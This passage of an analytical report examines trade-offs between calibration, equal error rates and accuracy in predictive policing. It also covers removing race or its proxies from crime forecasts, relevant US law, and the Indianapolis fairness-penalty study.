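The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still allows some calibrated forecasts whose flags have equal error rates. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, give the conditions for one to exist. In each group, the share of flags that are correct must be at least the cutoff, and the crime rate among unflagged cases must be below it.

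The third row of the table meets this condition. After the extra patrols in A, both areas have a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 40%. Crime occurs on 17% of flagged and 2.4% of unflagged cell-days in A, and on 50% and 10.5% in B. A model that used these four percentages as its scores would be calibrated, and flagging cell-days that score above 15% would give both areas the same error rates. The average scores would still differ, as the theorem requires, because cell-days with a crime would average 11% in A and 34% in B.

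But this is a poor way to forecast crime in A. The original model identified 60 cell-days with a 50% risk of crime. The new model gives them a risk of 17%, the same as it gives about 112 cell-days on which no crime occurs. This makes it harder for police to tell where in A a patrol is needed, and it doesn't help anyone in B.

Chouldechova points out that calibration does not guarantee predictive parity either. With a cutoff of 15%, most flagged cells in one area might have a risk of 16%, while most in the other have a risk of 50%. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for turning calibrated scores into flags that are equally reliable in both groups. If the scores are off by at most three percentage points, the remaining gap in reliability is at most six percentage points.

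### Small tolerances

Few people would insist that error rates match to the last decimal. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore let each of their conditions fail by a small proportion ε. The base rates must then lie within f(ε) of each other, or else cell-days with a crime must have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

For a tolerance of 1%, f is 0.105. The base rates of A and B differ by 0.15, so the average score of cell-days with a crime would have to be at least 89.5%. For a tolerance of 5%, f is 0.32 and the theorem no longer constrains A and B, because its bound is loose. If the model stays exactly calibrated and only the average scores may differ by 5%, the equation for y shows that cell-days with a crime in A would still need an average score of about 94%.

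Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They let the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the PPV each differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They found many combinations of rates that met these limits, even when base rates were up to 20 points apart.

They then tested this on real data about exams, loans, diabetes and US census respondents. For each dataset, they looked for a list of k people that met the limits and in which 30% were false positives. In 29 of 32 cases, such a list existed for at least some values of k. They conclude that the impossibility theorem is not a rigid barrier in practice.

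I would not infer from this that a crime forecast can easily meet all three criteria.

Bell and colleagues chose their lists with the outcomes already known, so they showed that a fair list exists, but not that a model could find it in advance. They found fewer solutions when the outcome was rare. For one Ukrainian exam result, with base rates of 4.3% for women and 10.7% for men, no value of k had a solution. Crime is about as rare in the Chicago data and much rarer in most forecasts.

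A tolerance in percentage points is also easy to meet when police can flag only a few cells. Suppose they flag 1% of a city divided into two areas of equal size. Even if every flag were wrong and fell in the same area, the false positive rates would differ by only two or three points. The forecast would meet a five-point tolerance even though one area received all of the fruitless patrols. The ratio between the two rates is more informative here.

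### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Pleiss and colleagues study forecasts that must be calibrated but need to equalize only one kind of error between groups. Their method makes the forecast worse for the group it serves better, by replacing the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's average.

Suppose cell-days with a crime have an average score of 30% in A and 40% in B, and the city wants the two averages to be equal. The method replaces a random half of B's scores with B's base rate of 20%, which lowers the 40% to 30%. The scores remain calibrated, but half of B's scores no longer distinguish riskier cell-days from safer ones. The average score of B's crime-free cell-days also rises from 15% to 17.5%, compared with 3.7% in A, so equalising one error widens the gap in the other.

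Equalising false positives is even harder. The least informative calibrated forecast for A gives every cell-day a score of 5%, so the average score for A's crime-free cell-days cannot exceed 5%. The average for B's crime-free cell-days would have to fall to 5% as well. By the equation above, B's cell-days with a crime would then need an average score of 80%, which is possible only with a far better model of B.

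Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem with COMPAS. They could not equalise false positives while keeping the scores calibrated. On income data, they equalised false negatives between men and women, but the gap in false positives grew. They prove that no method can do better if the scores must be calibrated and the underlying models cannot be improved.

Improving the models is the more attractive option. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes a way to equalise one error rate without discarding scores at random, by varying how much information the decision-maker gathers about each group. For crime forecasting, this might mean collecting better data on the areas where the forecast performs worst.

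Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, question whether base rates are fixed. In their model, people decide whether to obey a rule partly because of how an algorithm will classify them and the consequences of that classification. An institution can first equalise the error rates and then adjust the penalties or rewards until both groups obey equally often. The base rates are then equal, so predictive parity holds too. However, the same classification may have different consequences for members of different groups.

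In policing, that could mean that a flag leads to harsher enforcement in one area than in the other, which many residents would consider worse than unequal error rates. The model also relies on the assumption that people respond to how the algorithm will classify them, but burglars usually don't know which cells are on that day's map.

### Mixed and segregated cities

The conflict is weaker where groups live in the same areas. Suppose again that A is 80% White and 20% Black, that B is the reverse, and that all cells have the same number of residents. Counting each cell-day once per resident gives base rates of 8% for White people and 17% for Black people. The original flags then have false positive rates of 5.2% and 12.3%, a ratio of 2.4, compared with 4.75 under complete segregation. If both areas were half White and half Black, the base rates would be equal and the conflict would disappear.

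The model of Kleinberg and colleagues covers both mixed cells and segregated cities. It scores people by their recorded features, so people with the same features get the same score whatever their group. Neighbours in a mixed cell share all the features that a place-based forecast uses. In a segregated city, a cell's features show which group lives there.

Segregation also determines which remedies are available. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that a separate cutoff for each group can equalise error rates. A court could in principle apply different cutoffs to two defendants from the same street, but police cannot flag a cell for only some of its residents, so they can only vary the cutoff by area. Varying it by area gives police the most control over each group's error rates in segregated cities, where the conflict between calibration and equal error rates is also greatest.

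In the table, A gained about 112 flags and B lost none, but a department with only 300 patrols has to take every new flag in A from B. To equalize the false positive rates, it has to move about 72 flags, assuming that half of the flags it gives up in B were correct and that the new ones in A go to random unflagged cell-days. Both false positive rates are then about 10.5%. The patrols now coincide with about 116 crimes instead of 150, and the share of crimes missed rises to 58% in B and falls to 37% in A. The department would miss fewer crimes if it first gave up the flags in B that were least likely to be correct.

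### Are unequal error rates unfair?

This conflict matters only if error rates are worth equalising, which Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt. An example shows why. A city has busy streets, each with a 40% chance of a crime on a given day, and quiet streets, each with a 2% chance. The north has 100 busy and 900 quiet streets, the south has 500 of each, and police flag every busy street.

| | North | South |
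|---|---|---|
| Streets with a crime | 58 | 210 |
| False positive rate | 60 ÷ 942 = 6.4% | 300 ÷ 790 = 38% |
| False negative rate | 18 ÷ 58 = 31% | 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8% |

Police treat equally risky streets identically, but the false positive rate is six times as high in the south as in the north. To close the gap, they would have to ignore some busy streets in the south or patrol some quiet ones in the north.

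Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates are averages over all cases on one side of the cutoff, including those nowhere near it, whereas unequal treatment depends on where the cutoff lies. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example from police searches. Two imaginary police forces search each group equally often and find contraband equally often, but only one of them applies a different standard of suspicion to each group. The researchers therefore estimate the standards directly.

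*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) makes a related philosophical argument about two sections of a course whose students deserve different grades. The false positive rate for B grades is 40% in one section and 15% in the other, but a student may still have good reason to prefer the section with the 40% rate. Long argues that a group's false positive rate does not measure any individual's risk of being misjudged. Unequal false positive rates alone are not evidence of unequal risk, although miscalibration and unequal cutoffs are.

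The objection is right that a gap in error rates does not prove discrimination, but it is less helpful for checking a crime forecast. A forecast that flags the top cells of a single ranking applies the same cutoff everywhere, so it automatically passes the test of equal standards. Any unfairness would have to come from the scores, which may be too coarse to distinguish safe streets from dangerous ones or may be based on biased crime records. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) adds that base rates differ partly because of past racism, including redlining and stop-and-frisk policing, and asks whether an error harms a Black person more than a White one.

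The argument also changes when the forecast is about places. A defendant's risk score partly reflects that person's own record. On a busy street, the forecast flags a resident's home because of what other people do there, and the resident may be no more likely to offend than anyone in the north. A forecast that treats equally risky streets alike can therefore still treat equally innocent people differently.

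Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates lead to unequal burdens. If a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, the average penalties for non-offenders in two groups differ by the extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. Similarly, if each flag brings an hour of patrol, a street in the south gets an average of 23 minutes of patrol on a crime-free day and a street in the north gets 4, even if every score is correct.

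Chouldechova limits the argument to cases where a high-risk label leads to a penalty. If patrols mainly protect people, the north has more reason to complain, because the forecast misses 31% of its crimes. Berk (2021) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement* that such trade-offs have no technical fix and that the political process has to settle them. If districts have different crime rates, a city council that equalises one measure will leave some residents worse off by another.

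## What happens to accuracy when race and features correlated with it are removed?

A city that does not want to choose between these measures may prefer to keep race out of the forecast. Johndrow and Lum (2017) note in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* that some vendors of crime forecasts have advertised their products as fair because race is not an input. How much this achieves depends on how thoroughly designers remove race.

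| Step | What the designer does | What can still reveal race |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | Deletes the racial make-up of each cell | Income, housing, location, past crime |
| Suppression | Also deletes features closely correlated with race, such as income, household type or renting | Location, past crime, combinations of weaker correlates |
| Repair | Transforms the remaining features until they carry no information about race | Nothing, if the repair is complete |

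The terms "unawareness" and "suppression" appear in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025). "Repair" comes from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014).

In theory, deleting a feature cannot improve the best possible forecast of recorded crime, because a model could always give a useless feature no weight. The loss in accuracy depends on how much the feature adds to the others. If income and past crime already contain nearly all the information about risk that race does, deleting race has almost no effect on accuracy or on who gets patrolled. With limited data, deleting a feature can improve accuracy, because it leaves the model fewer chance patterns to fit.

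### Deleting race alone

Research on reoffending shows that removing race from a model has little effect and sacrifices little accuracy. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) left race out of their models, then added it to measure the difference. Accuracy rose slightly for some methods and fell for random forests, which average many decision trees and probably overfitted. The other features already predicted race fairly well, which helps to explain why adding it made so little difference. Some earlier studies had found race important for accurate predictions.

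Johndrow and Lum trained a random forest on the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, using age, sex and criminal record but not race. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the model still wrongly classified 24% of Black defendants and 13% of White defendants as likely to be rearrested. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) reports a similar failure for linear models, including on data about crime in US communities.

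Removing race probably matters even less in place-based forecasts. PredPol's model uses only past crimes, so it has no racial or economic features to remove, but its forecasts fell disproportionately on Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

Past crime counts can be a very good proxy for the kind of area a cell is in. Suppose every cell in area A has a crime on 5% of days and every cell in area B on 20%. Over a year, a cell in A will have about 18 days with a crime, give or take 4, and a cell in B about 73, give or take 8. These ranges are far apart, so a model with a year of counts can distinguish A from B without any racial data, and adding residents' race would not improve the forecast.

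Past crime counts are less informative when crime is rare. If the expected number of robberies a year is 0.4 for a cell in area A and 1.5 for a cell in area B, many cells in both areas will have none or one in a given year. A single cell's history is then a poor guide to its risk, and features of the neighbourhood can improve the estimate. Removing race or income should therefore reduce accuracy more when the crime is rare, the cells are small, or the records cover only a few months.

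In a segregated city, a grid cell's coordinates largely reveal the race of its residents, and designers cannot remove the coordinates from a forecast of where crime will happen.

### Deleting income, housing and other correlates

Einarsson and colleagues came closest to a direct test on working patrol forecasts. They used SoundThinking's ResourceRouter at four unnamed agencies. The model scores 250-metre cells for each police shift, using about 150 features, including past crime, weather, nearby businesses and census data.

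Their procedure measures how much each feature contributes to the forecast and how strongly it correlates with the share of residents who are Black, Hispanic, White or non-White. It deletes features that combine a high correlation with a large contribution, retrains the model on the rest and repeats. Retraining matters because a deleted feature's influence often passes to a related one, which may then cross the threshold for deletion. The procedure stops when no feature is above that threshold, after five rounds, or if the AUC has fallen by more than 10%.

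The features that most often had a correlation above 0.5 with race or ethnicity were the poverty rate, the share of homes that are rented, median household income and a cell's column in the map grid, which is how far east or west it lies.

Accuracy barely changed. At one agency, the researchers deleted features linked to the Hispanic share of residents. After five rounds of deletions, the mean AUC went from 0.842 to 0.836 for burglary, from 0.911 to 0.907 for larceny and from 0.866 to 0.871 for car theft. Repeated runs of the same model differed by about as much. At another agency, the AUC for violent crime stayed at 0.87 after five rounds of deleting features linked to the Black share of residents.

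Einarsson and colleagues attribute this to redundancy: the remaining features contained much of the same information. But that also makes the result less reassuring, because if calls to the police can stand in for poverty and renting, the new model may send patrols to the same places as the old one. The researchers raise this possibility but don't report which neighbourhoods the new model flagged. They had also added extra census features to the production model before the test, so that there would be more to delete. Some of the deletions may therefore have had little effect on accuracy because the model had not needed those features to begin with.

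In *Analyzing the Impact of Foursquare and Streetlight Data with Human Demographics*, Bappee, Petry and colleagues (2020) added features to a basic model instead of removing them. They predicted whether a crime would occur in each of 599 small census areas in Halifax, Canada, during a three-hour period. They trained the models on twelve months of data and tested them on the next twelve.

| Features | Accuracy | F1 score |
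|---|---|---|
| Time and past crime only | 59.9% | 0.647 |
| Plus demographic features | 69.9% | 0.695 |
| Plus streetlights | 68.5% | 0.683 |
| Plus streetlights and types of venue | 69.5% | 0.682 |
| All features, including check-ins on a social network | 70.0% | 0.693 |

Adding demographic features to a model that used only time and past crime raised accuracy by ten percentage points. Adding data on streetlights and venues, such as shops and bars, instead raised it almost as much. Judging by the last two rows, removing the demographic features from the full model would lower accuracy by about half a percentage point and F1 by about one point.

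The demographic group had 32 features, covering population density, housing, income and commuting as well as the presence of Indigenous people and visible minorities, so these results don't show how much race alone contributed. The accuracy figures should also be read cautiously, because a neural network that Bappee and colleagues used for comparison had an accuracy of 71.8%, higher than any model in the table, but an AUC no better than chance.

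Other kinds of data can also replace demographics. In *Once Upon a Crime*, Bogomolov, Lepri and colleagues (2014) predicted high-crime areas in London 6% more accurately from mobile phone activity than from statistics about each borough's population. But if phone activity or streetlights differ between Black and White neighbourhoods, replacing census data with them may not make the forecast fairer.

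### What predicts violence in Cleveland and Detroit

Pear, Smirniotis and Kagawa (2025) show in *Predicting neighborhood-level violence from features of the physical and social environment* that many features of a neighbourhood can carry similar information. They used 55 features to predict violence in 177 census tracts in Cleveland and 297 in Detroit between 2011 and 2019. The features described buildings, public services, housing turnover, income, race and historic redlining, but did not include past crime.

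For Cleveland, the correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.89 for violent crime and 0.65 for violent crime with a firearm. The researchers ranked the features by their Shapley values, which measure how much each feature changes the prediction on average across many combinations of the other features.

| Violent crime | Shapley value | Violent crime with a firearm | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
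| Homes for two to four families per square mile | 0.176 | Buildings in poor condition per square mile | 0.141 |
| Density of roads | 0.111 | Homes for two to four families per square mile | 0.103 |
| Commercial buildings per square mile | 0.088 | Share of residents who are White | 0.099 |
| Use of public transport | 0.053 | Share of children in private school | 0.076 |
| Share of residents near or below the poverty line | 0.053 | Unemployment | 0.073 |
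| Share of residents who are White | 0.035 | Share of properties behind on tax | 0.062 |

Buildings and roads mattered more than race in predicting violent crime overall, partly because the model predicted crimes per square mile, which tend to be higher where homes and shops are denser. For firearm violence, the White share of residents was the third most important predictor, and tracts with a higher share had less of it.

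A feature's Shapley value does not reliably show how much accuracy a model would lose without it, because correlated features share the credit. Pear and colleagues checked for this by deleting 18 features that were highly correlated with others, and the model performed essentially as well as before. However, deleting some correlates of race made the firearm model rely more on others, with racial segregation, economic segregation and the old redlining grades moving into its top ten features.

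The 0.89 probably overstates how well such a model would forecast crime. The researchers tested it on a random fifth of the data, so the training data included most of the same tracts in other years, and neither buildings nor crime change much from one year to the next. Detroit adds little evidence because the only usable data there were on homicides, recorded by where the victim had lived, and the homicide models did poorly in both cities.

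The claim that race adds little once a model has a cell's crime history is plausible, but it rests mostly on indirect evidence. The most informative experiment would remove only race from a forecast that already uses location and recent crime, then compare the accuracy and the flagged cells of the two versions. The Halifax study, the Cleveland study, and Einarsson and colleagues did not do this, and few others have come close. *NORA* (2026), a demonstration of an AI agent that does spatial research, fitted seven models with and without race to crime in 169 Atlanta tracts, but its clearest finding was that some models failed badly in parts of the city they had not been trained on.

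### Transforming features until they reveal nothing about race

Feldman and colleagues start by testing whether the best available model can predict race from the features. If it cannot, no forecast based on those features can differ much by race. Otherwise, the features need repair.

Their repair replaces each value with one that depends only on its rank within its group. Suppose a cell in A had 12 burglaries last year and a cell in B had 40, each more than 90% of the cells in its area. The repair gives both cells the median of the two values, which for two groups is the midpoint, 26. Once this is done at every rank, burglary counts have the same distribution in A and B. The order of cells within each area stays the same, but the forecast can no longer use the fact that the cell in B had more than three times as many burglaries as the cell in A.

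Designers can also repair the data partially, by moving each value a fraction λ of the way:

repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

With λ = 0.5, the cell in A gets 19 burglaries and the cell in B gets 33.

Feldman and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on data about people. They calculated the share of correct predictions for each of the two outcomes and averaged them, so guessing scores 50%. Repairing income data by gender lowered the score only from 74% to 72%. Repairing German credit data by age lowered it from 72% to 50%, no better than guessing.

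Repairing each feature separately can leave information about race in their combinations. Two features might each have the same distribution in A and B, but be high together in B and never in A. Johndrow and Lum therefore repair the features in sequence, adjusting the first for race and each later one for race and the adjusted earlier features. For each feature, they estimate where a value ranks among cases with the same race and the same adjusted earlier features, then replace it with the value at that rank in the whole population. If they estimate these ranks correctly, the full set of adjusted features is independent of race. The method also works for continuous traits, which is useful for cells because most have residents from more than one group.

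On the Broward County data, the chained repair lowered the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.71, but it greatly changed who was affected by the errors.

| | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 24% | 18% | 13% | 22% |
| Share of high-risk labels that were correct | 71% | 75% | 67% | 63% |

The repair made the false positive rates more similar but the labels' reliability less similar, as expected given that equalizing one conflicts with equalizing the other when recorded base rates differ. Johndrow and Lum accept this because they think rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending. They argue that without good evidence of how much reoffending really differs by race, the reasonable default is to assume it does not. Someone who thinks most of the recorded difference is real will see the same table as evidence that the repair made the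 predictions worse for White defendants.

### Why repair can be expensive for places

A fully repaired forecast always satisfies demographic parity, because features with the same distribution in every group produce equally distributed flags. In the example of areas A and B, each area would receive 150 of the 300 flags.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, use this to set a lower limit on the errors. If a model flags a share q of cell-days in each area, it must misclassify at least |q − p| of them in an area with base rate p, because the number of flags differs from the number of crimes by that much. Adding the two areas gives

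error in A + error in B ≥ |p(A) − p(B)|

With base rates of 5% and 20%, the error rates in A and B must add up to at least 15 percentage points after repair, which would make a perfect forecast much worse. But the original forecast in the example already misclassified 5% of cell-days in A and 20% in B, a total of 25 points. Forecasts of rare events already make many errors, so the bound often does not prove that repair would reduce their accuracy.

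Experiments suggest that accuracy can fall a lot when racial information is removed. Using a dataset on crime in about 2,000 US communities, Parikh and colleagues made the features inside their model nearly uninformative about a community's racial composition. The gap between groups in the share predicted to be high-crime fell from 43 percentage points to 5, but the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.67, and the gap in error rates widened from 0.20 to 0.28. A milder method, which removed racial information only among communities with the same outcome, kept the AUC at 0.85 but left the gap in predictions at 40 points and did not narrow the gap in error rates.

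The researchers also tested versions of their datasets in which they had widened the difference in base rates, so the drop to 0.67 is better evidence that the loss can be large than of how large it would be in a real city. On the same community data, the fair linear model in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* lost about 15–20% on a version of R², a measure of how much variation a model explains.

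Both losses are much larger than the 0.01 in Broward County, probably because the community data consist largely of demographic and economic features that differ sharply between Black and White communities, whereas age, sex and criminal record vary widely within each race. Patrol forecasts probably resemble the community data more in segregated cities and the Broward County data more in mixed ones.

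### How deleting a trait can harm a group

Removing race can also make a forecast less fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from courts, where women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. A score that leaves out gender overstates women's risk, so judges who rely on it may detain women who are less dangerous than the men they release.

Removing a feature correlated with race can also hide differences in risk between neighbourhoods. In a hypothetical city, half the poor cells are home mainly to recent immigrants and have a crime on 6% of days, while the other half have one on 14%. A model that uses poverty but not immigration gives all the poor cells a risk of 10%. If police patrol every cell with a predicted risk above 8%, they patrol the immigrant cells even though the actual risk there is only 6%. If they can patrol only half of the poor cells, the model cannot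 help them choose the half where days with a crime are more than twice as common.

This argument is weaker when the model includes past crime, because the low crime recorded in cells with many immigrants would soon lower their scores. It is strongest when crime records are sparse, but that is also when removing a feature reduces accuracy the most.

### How deleting a feature can improve a forecast

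So far, accuracy has meant how well a model predicts recorded crime. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that adding a feature can improve predictions of the recorded outcome while worsening predictions of the true outcome.

Suppose police detect 60% of drug offences in heavily patrolled cells and 30% in lightly patrolled ones, while both kinds of cell really have 30 offences in an average year. Last year, police recorded 12 offences in each of two cells. If offending falls halfway back to the average each year, the following happens:

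| | Heavily patrolled cell | Lightly patrolled cell |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded last year | 12 | 12 |
| Actual last year | 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 | 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40 |
| Actual this year | 25 | 35 |
| Recorded this year | 0.6 × 25 = 15 | 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 |

A model that uses only last year's records predicts about 12.75 recorded offences in each cell. A model that also uses the level of patrol correctly predicts 15 in the cell where 25 offences occurred and 10.5 in the cell where 35 occurred. The second model is more accurate when tested against recorded offences, but it ranks the cell with fewer actual offences higher.

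The general result compares a model that predicts the recorded outcome from features X with one that also uses a feature Z. Measured by the average squared error in predicting the true outcome,

error with Z − error without Z = V − 2C

Among cases with the same X, V is the variance that Z adds to the predictions, and C is the covariance between the predictions and the true outcome. Both are averaged over X. Including Z lowers the average squared error only if C is more than half of V, and because V cannot be negative, C must be positive. In the example, V is 5.1 and C is −11.3, so using the level of patrol raises the error by 27.6.

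The condition is simpler for a single feature that enters the model linearly. Designers should leave it out if, among cases with the same X, it correlates with the recorded and true outcomes in opposite directions, or if it has no correlation with the true outcome. This tends to happen when the feature affects what police record but has little to do with actual crime. If the records differ from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice to include more information still holds.

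Nobody can observe how a feature correlates with actual crime. In the example, suppose heavily patrolled cells really had more crime in an average year than the other cells, which averaged 30 offences. Using the level of patrol would move the forecast in the right direction only if the heavily patrolled cells averaged more than 50. Two analysts with identical records should therefore make opposite choices about removing it if one believes that average is above 50 and the other believes it is below.

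Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that the effect of removing a feature depends on assumptions about actual offending. Using data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, they predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, with and without an indicator for heavily policed districts. They then simulated actual offending under different assumptions. Leaving out the indicator improved predictions of offending if people from heavily policed districts offended less than others with the same age and record, and worsened them if those people offended much more.

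The evidence from healthcare is stronger because it includes a direct measure of need. Hospitals often use predicted spending to choose patients for extra care, although Black patients tend to incur lower costs than equally sick White patients. A model that predicted spending from 128 measures of current health selected more patients who later had several chronic illnesses, and more Black patients, than a model that also used demographics and past spending (150 features in all). This held however many places the programme had.

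For place-based forecasts, the result supports leaving out features that mainly reflect where police look, especially for drug offences. It gives less reason to leave income out of a burglary forecast, because most burglary records come from victims. Removing features also doesn't correct the past crime counts. In the example, the simpler model still treats the two cells as equal, although one had twice as many offences.

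### Why fairness requires racial data, and what US law allows

Each method that removes race more thoroughly than simple deletion requires data on race. Einarsson and colleagues had to correlate every feature with race to decide which ones to cut, and found that the list differed by city and type of crime. A repair has to rank each cell within its group. A model that must share patrols equally needs the population of each group in every cell, as the Indianapolis model does for its fairness penalty. Without these figures, it could not measure or reduce the inequality in its patrols.

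Using race to forecast crime creates a legal problem in the United States. Under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, courts apply strict scrutiny when a government classifies people by race. The government must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A forecast that raised a cell's risk score because its residents are Black would probably face this test, and would be hard to defend if race added little accuracy.

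The law allows the use of proxies for race much more readily than the use of race itself. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a test for police recruits that Black applicants failed far more often than White ones, because unequal effects do not violate the Constitution without a discriminatory purpose. On this reasoning, a forecast based on past crime or income would normally be lawful even if it sent most patrols to Black neighbourhoods. Employment law is stricter. Feldman and colleagues recount that in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the court ruled that an employer could not rely on intelligence tests and diplomas that were largely correlated with race, even though its rules did not mention race.

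Using race as a constraint is also legally risky. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions and repeated that governments may not pursue racial balance for its own sake. A rule that each group must receive patrols in proportion to its population looks much like racial balancing. Remedies for unequal effects can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had passed, and the court found that this discriminated against those who had done well.

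A city could reply that governments may use race to remedy specific discrimination of their own, so a constraint would be easier to defend if the city could show that biased policing had distorted its crime records. It could also argue that a forecast scores places and does not classify individuals. In a 2007 case on school assignment, *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1*, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that officials could consider the racial make-up of neighbourhoods when drawing attendance zones, probably without triggering strict scrutiny. But Kennedy wrote only for himself on this point, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on racial data in crime forecasts.

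Deleting features because they correlate with race also takes race into account, but it is probably legally safer than imposing a fairness constraint because the resulting forecast applies the same formula to every cell. Checking a finished forecast for racial disparities, as The Markup did with PredPol, carries the least legal risk, though the risk may rise if the department changes its patrols in response.

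## How much accuracy is lost when patrols must be shared evenly between racial groups?

A department can use data on race to share patrols evenly, rather than keeping race out of the forecast. In their 2018 study of Indianapolis, Mohler and colleagues included the number of White, Black and Hispanic residents in each cell and penalised forecasts that would lead to unequal patrols of the groups. In *Allocating Police Resources While Limiting Racial Inequality* (2020), the criminologist Andrew Wheeler kept the forecast unchanged and limited which cells police in New York could choose. Both studies found large losses in accuracy. The fairer patrol areas contained 29–77% as much crime as the original ones in Indianapolis, depending on the type of crime, and about 55% as much in New York, though smaller steps towards equality would have reduced accuracy less.

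### The fairness penalty in Indianapolis

The Indianapolis model is a Hawkes process, in which each crime temporarily raises the expected rate in its cell above a constant background rate μ. Mohler and colleagues calculated the background rate from features of the cell:

μ = exp(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + a₃z₃ + a₄z₄)

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are census estimates of the cell's White, Black and Hispanic populations, and z₄ is the average number of past crimes of the type in question. The coefficients a₁ to a₄ are the same for every cell. The population figures may improve the forecast, but they also let the fitting procedure move patrols. For instance, lowering the coefficient for Black residents lowers the scores of all cells where Black people live, and lowers them most where the most Black people live.

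The researchers then defined how much patrol each group receives. Every day, police patrol the 50 cells with the highest expected rates, and each of these cells gets the same amount of patrol. For group m,

pₘ = average number of the group's members living in flagged cells ÷ number of its members in the city

The measure of unfairness, F, adds up the squared differences between the groups:

F = (p_White − p_Black)² + (p_White − p_Hispanic)² + (p_Black − p_Hispanic)²

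The neutral model maximises the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model expects high rates in the places and at the times where crimes occurred. The fair model maximises

log-likelihood − χF

where χ is the weight on fairness. Mohler and colleagues set it to 100 million. This is less extreme than it sounds because F is tiny, but it is still a very heavy penalty. Suppose that on an average day 1% of White, 2% of Black and 3% of Hispanic residents live in flagged cells. F is then 0.0006, and the penalty is 60,000 points. If the data contain 10,000 crimes, a model would lose about as many points by dividing its expected rate at the place and time of every crime by 400. The fit to the crime data therefore counts for little until the groups are close to parity. Because F squares the differences, the penalty then weakens quickly. If the shares were 1%, 1.2% and 1.2%, it would be only 800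 points.

F changes abruptly whenever a cell enters or leaves the top 50, so fitting methods that follow the slope of the objective do not work. The researchers instead used the Nelder–Mead method, which compares the objective at several trial points and repeatedly replaces the worst one. It finds a local maximum, which may not be the best solution overall.

They fitted both models to crimes from 2012. For each day of 2013, they ranked the city's 300-metre cells and flagged the top 50, separately for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and motor vehicle theft.

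| | Neutral model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol per Black resident, as a share of patrol per White resident | 150–250% | Near 100%, except for assault and burglary |
| Patrol per Hispanic resident, as a share of patrol per White resident | 200–400% | Near 100%, except for assault and burglary |
| Predictive accuracy index (PAI) | 30–250% higher than the fair model's | 6 to over 15 |

For assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still received 20–35% more patrol than White residents under the fair model. Mohler and colleagues attribute this to fixing the weight in advance. Full parity for those two crimes would presumably have reduced accuracy by more than they measured.

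Each model flagged 50 cells of the same size, so the ratio of their PAIs is also the ratio of the number of crimes in those cells. For every 100 crimes in the neutral model's cells, the fair model's cells had 77 for the type of crime with the smallest loss of accuracy and 29 for the type with the largest.

A PAI of 6 is still much better than random patrol. The researchers add that the fair model may be more accurate than human analysts, whose PAI was below 3 in the earlier field trial. That comparison is weak because the analysts worked in other places. In Southwest Los Angeles, even the neutral Hawkes model had a PAI of only 3.5.

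Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol and sat on its board when they published these results. According to The Markup, the company did not share the study with its police clients, because it considered the study independent academic work. The Markup slightly overstates the disparity by reporting that the software would have targeted Black and Latino residents "up to 400 percent more" than White ones. The study found up to 400% as much patrol, which is 300% more.

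PredPol did not adopt the fair model. Robert Cheetham, who created the competing product HunchLab, told The Markup that HunchLab had evened out the number of predictions across neighbourhoods to keep police from using the maps as an excuse to spend too much time there.

### Did parity have to cost this much?

Mohler and colleagues tested only no penalty and one very heavy penalty, so they didn't measure how much accuracy a partial correction would lose. But it need not lose more than a proportional share of the full loss. If police alternated daily between the neutral model and the fair model, they would halve the differences in patrol per resident and still catch 64–88% as much crime as under the neutral model alone.

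Police could probably have reached full parity while losing less than the 71% of accuracy lost in the worst case. In a city that is 60% White, 30% Black and 10% Hispanic, roughly the make-up of Indianapolis at the time, the largest disparities in the study would mean that White people make up 34% of the residents of flagged cells. Parity requires 60%. If police swapped cells that are 20% White for cells that are 80% White, they would need to replace about 22 of the 50. If all 50 original cells had equal numbers of residents and crimes, and no crime occurred in the new ones, police would still catch 56% as much crime as before, compared with 29% in the study. They could catch more by replacing the cells with the least crime first. In a more mixed city, each replacement would change the racial balance less, so they would have to replace more cells.

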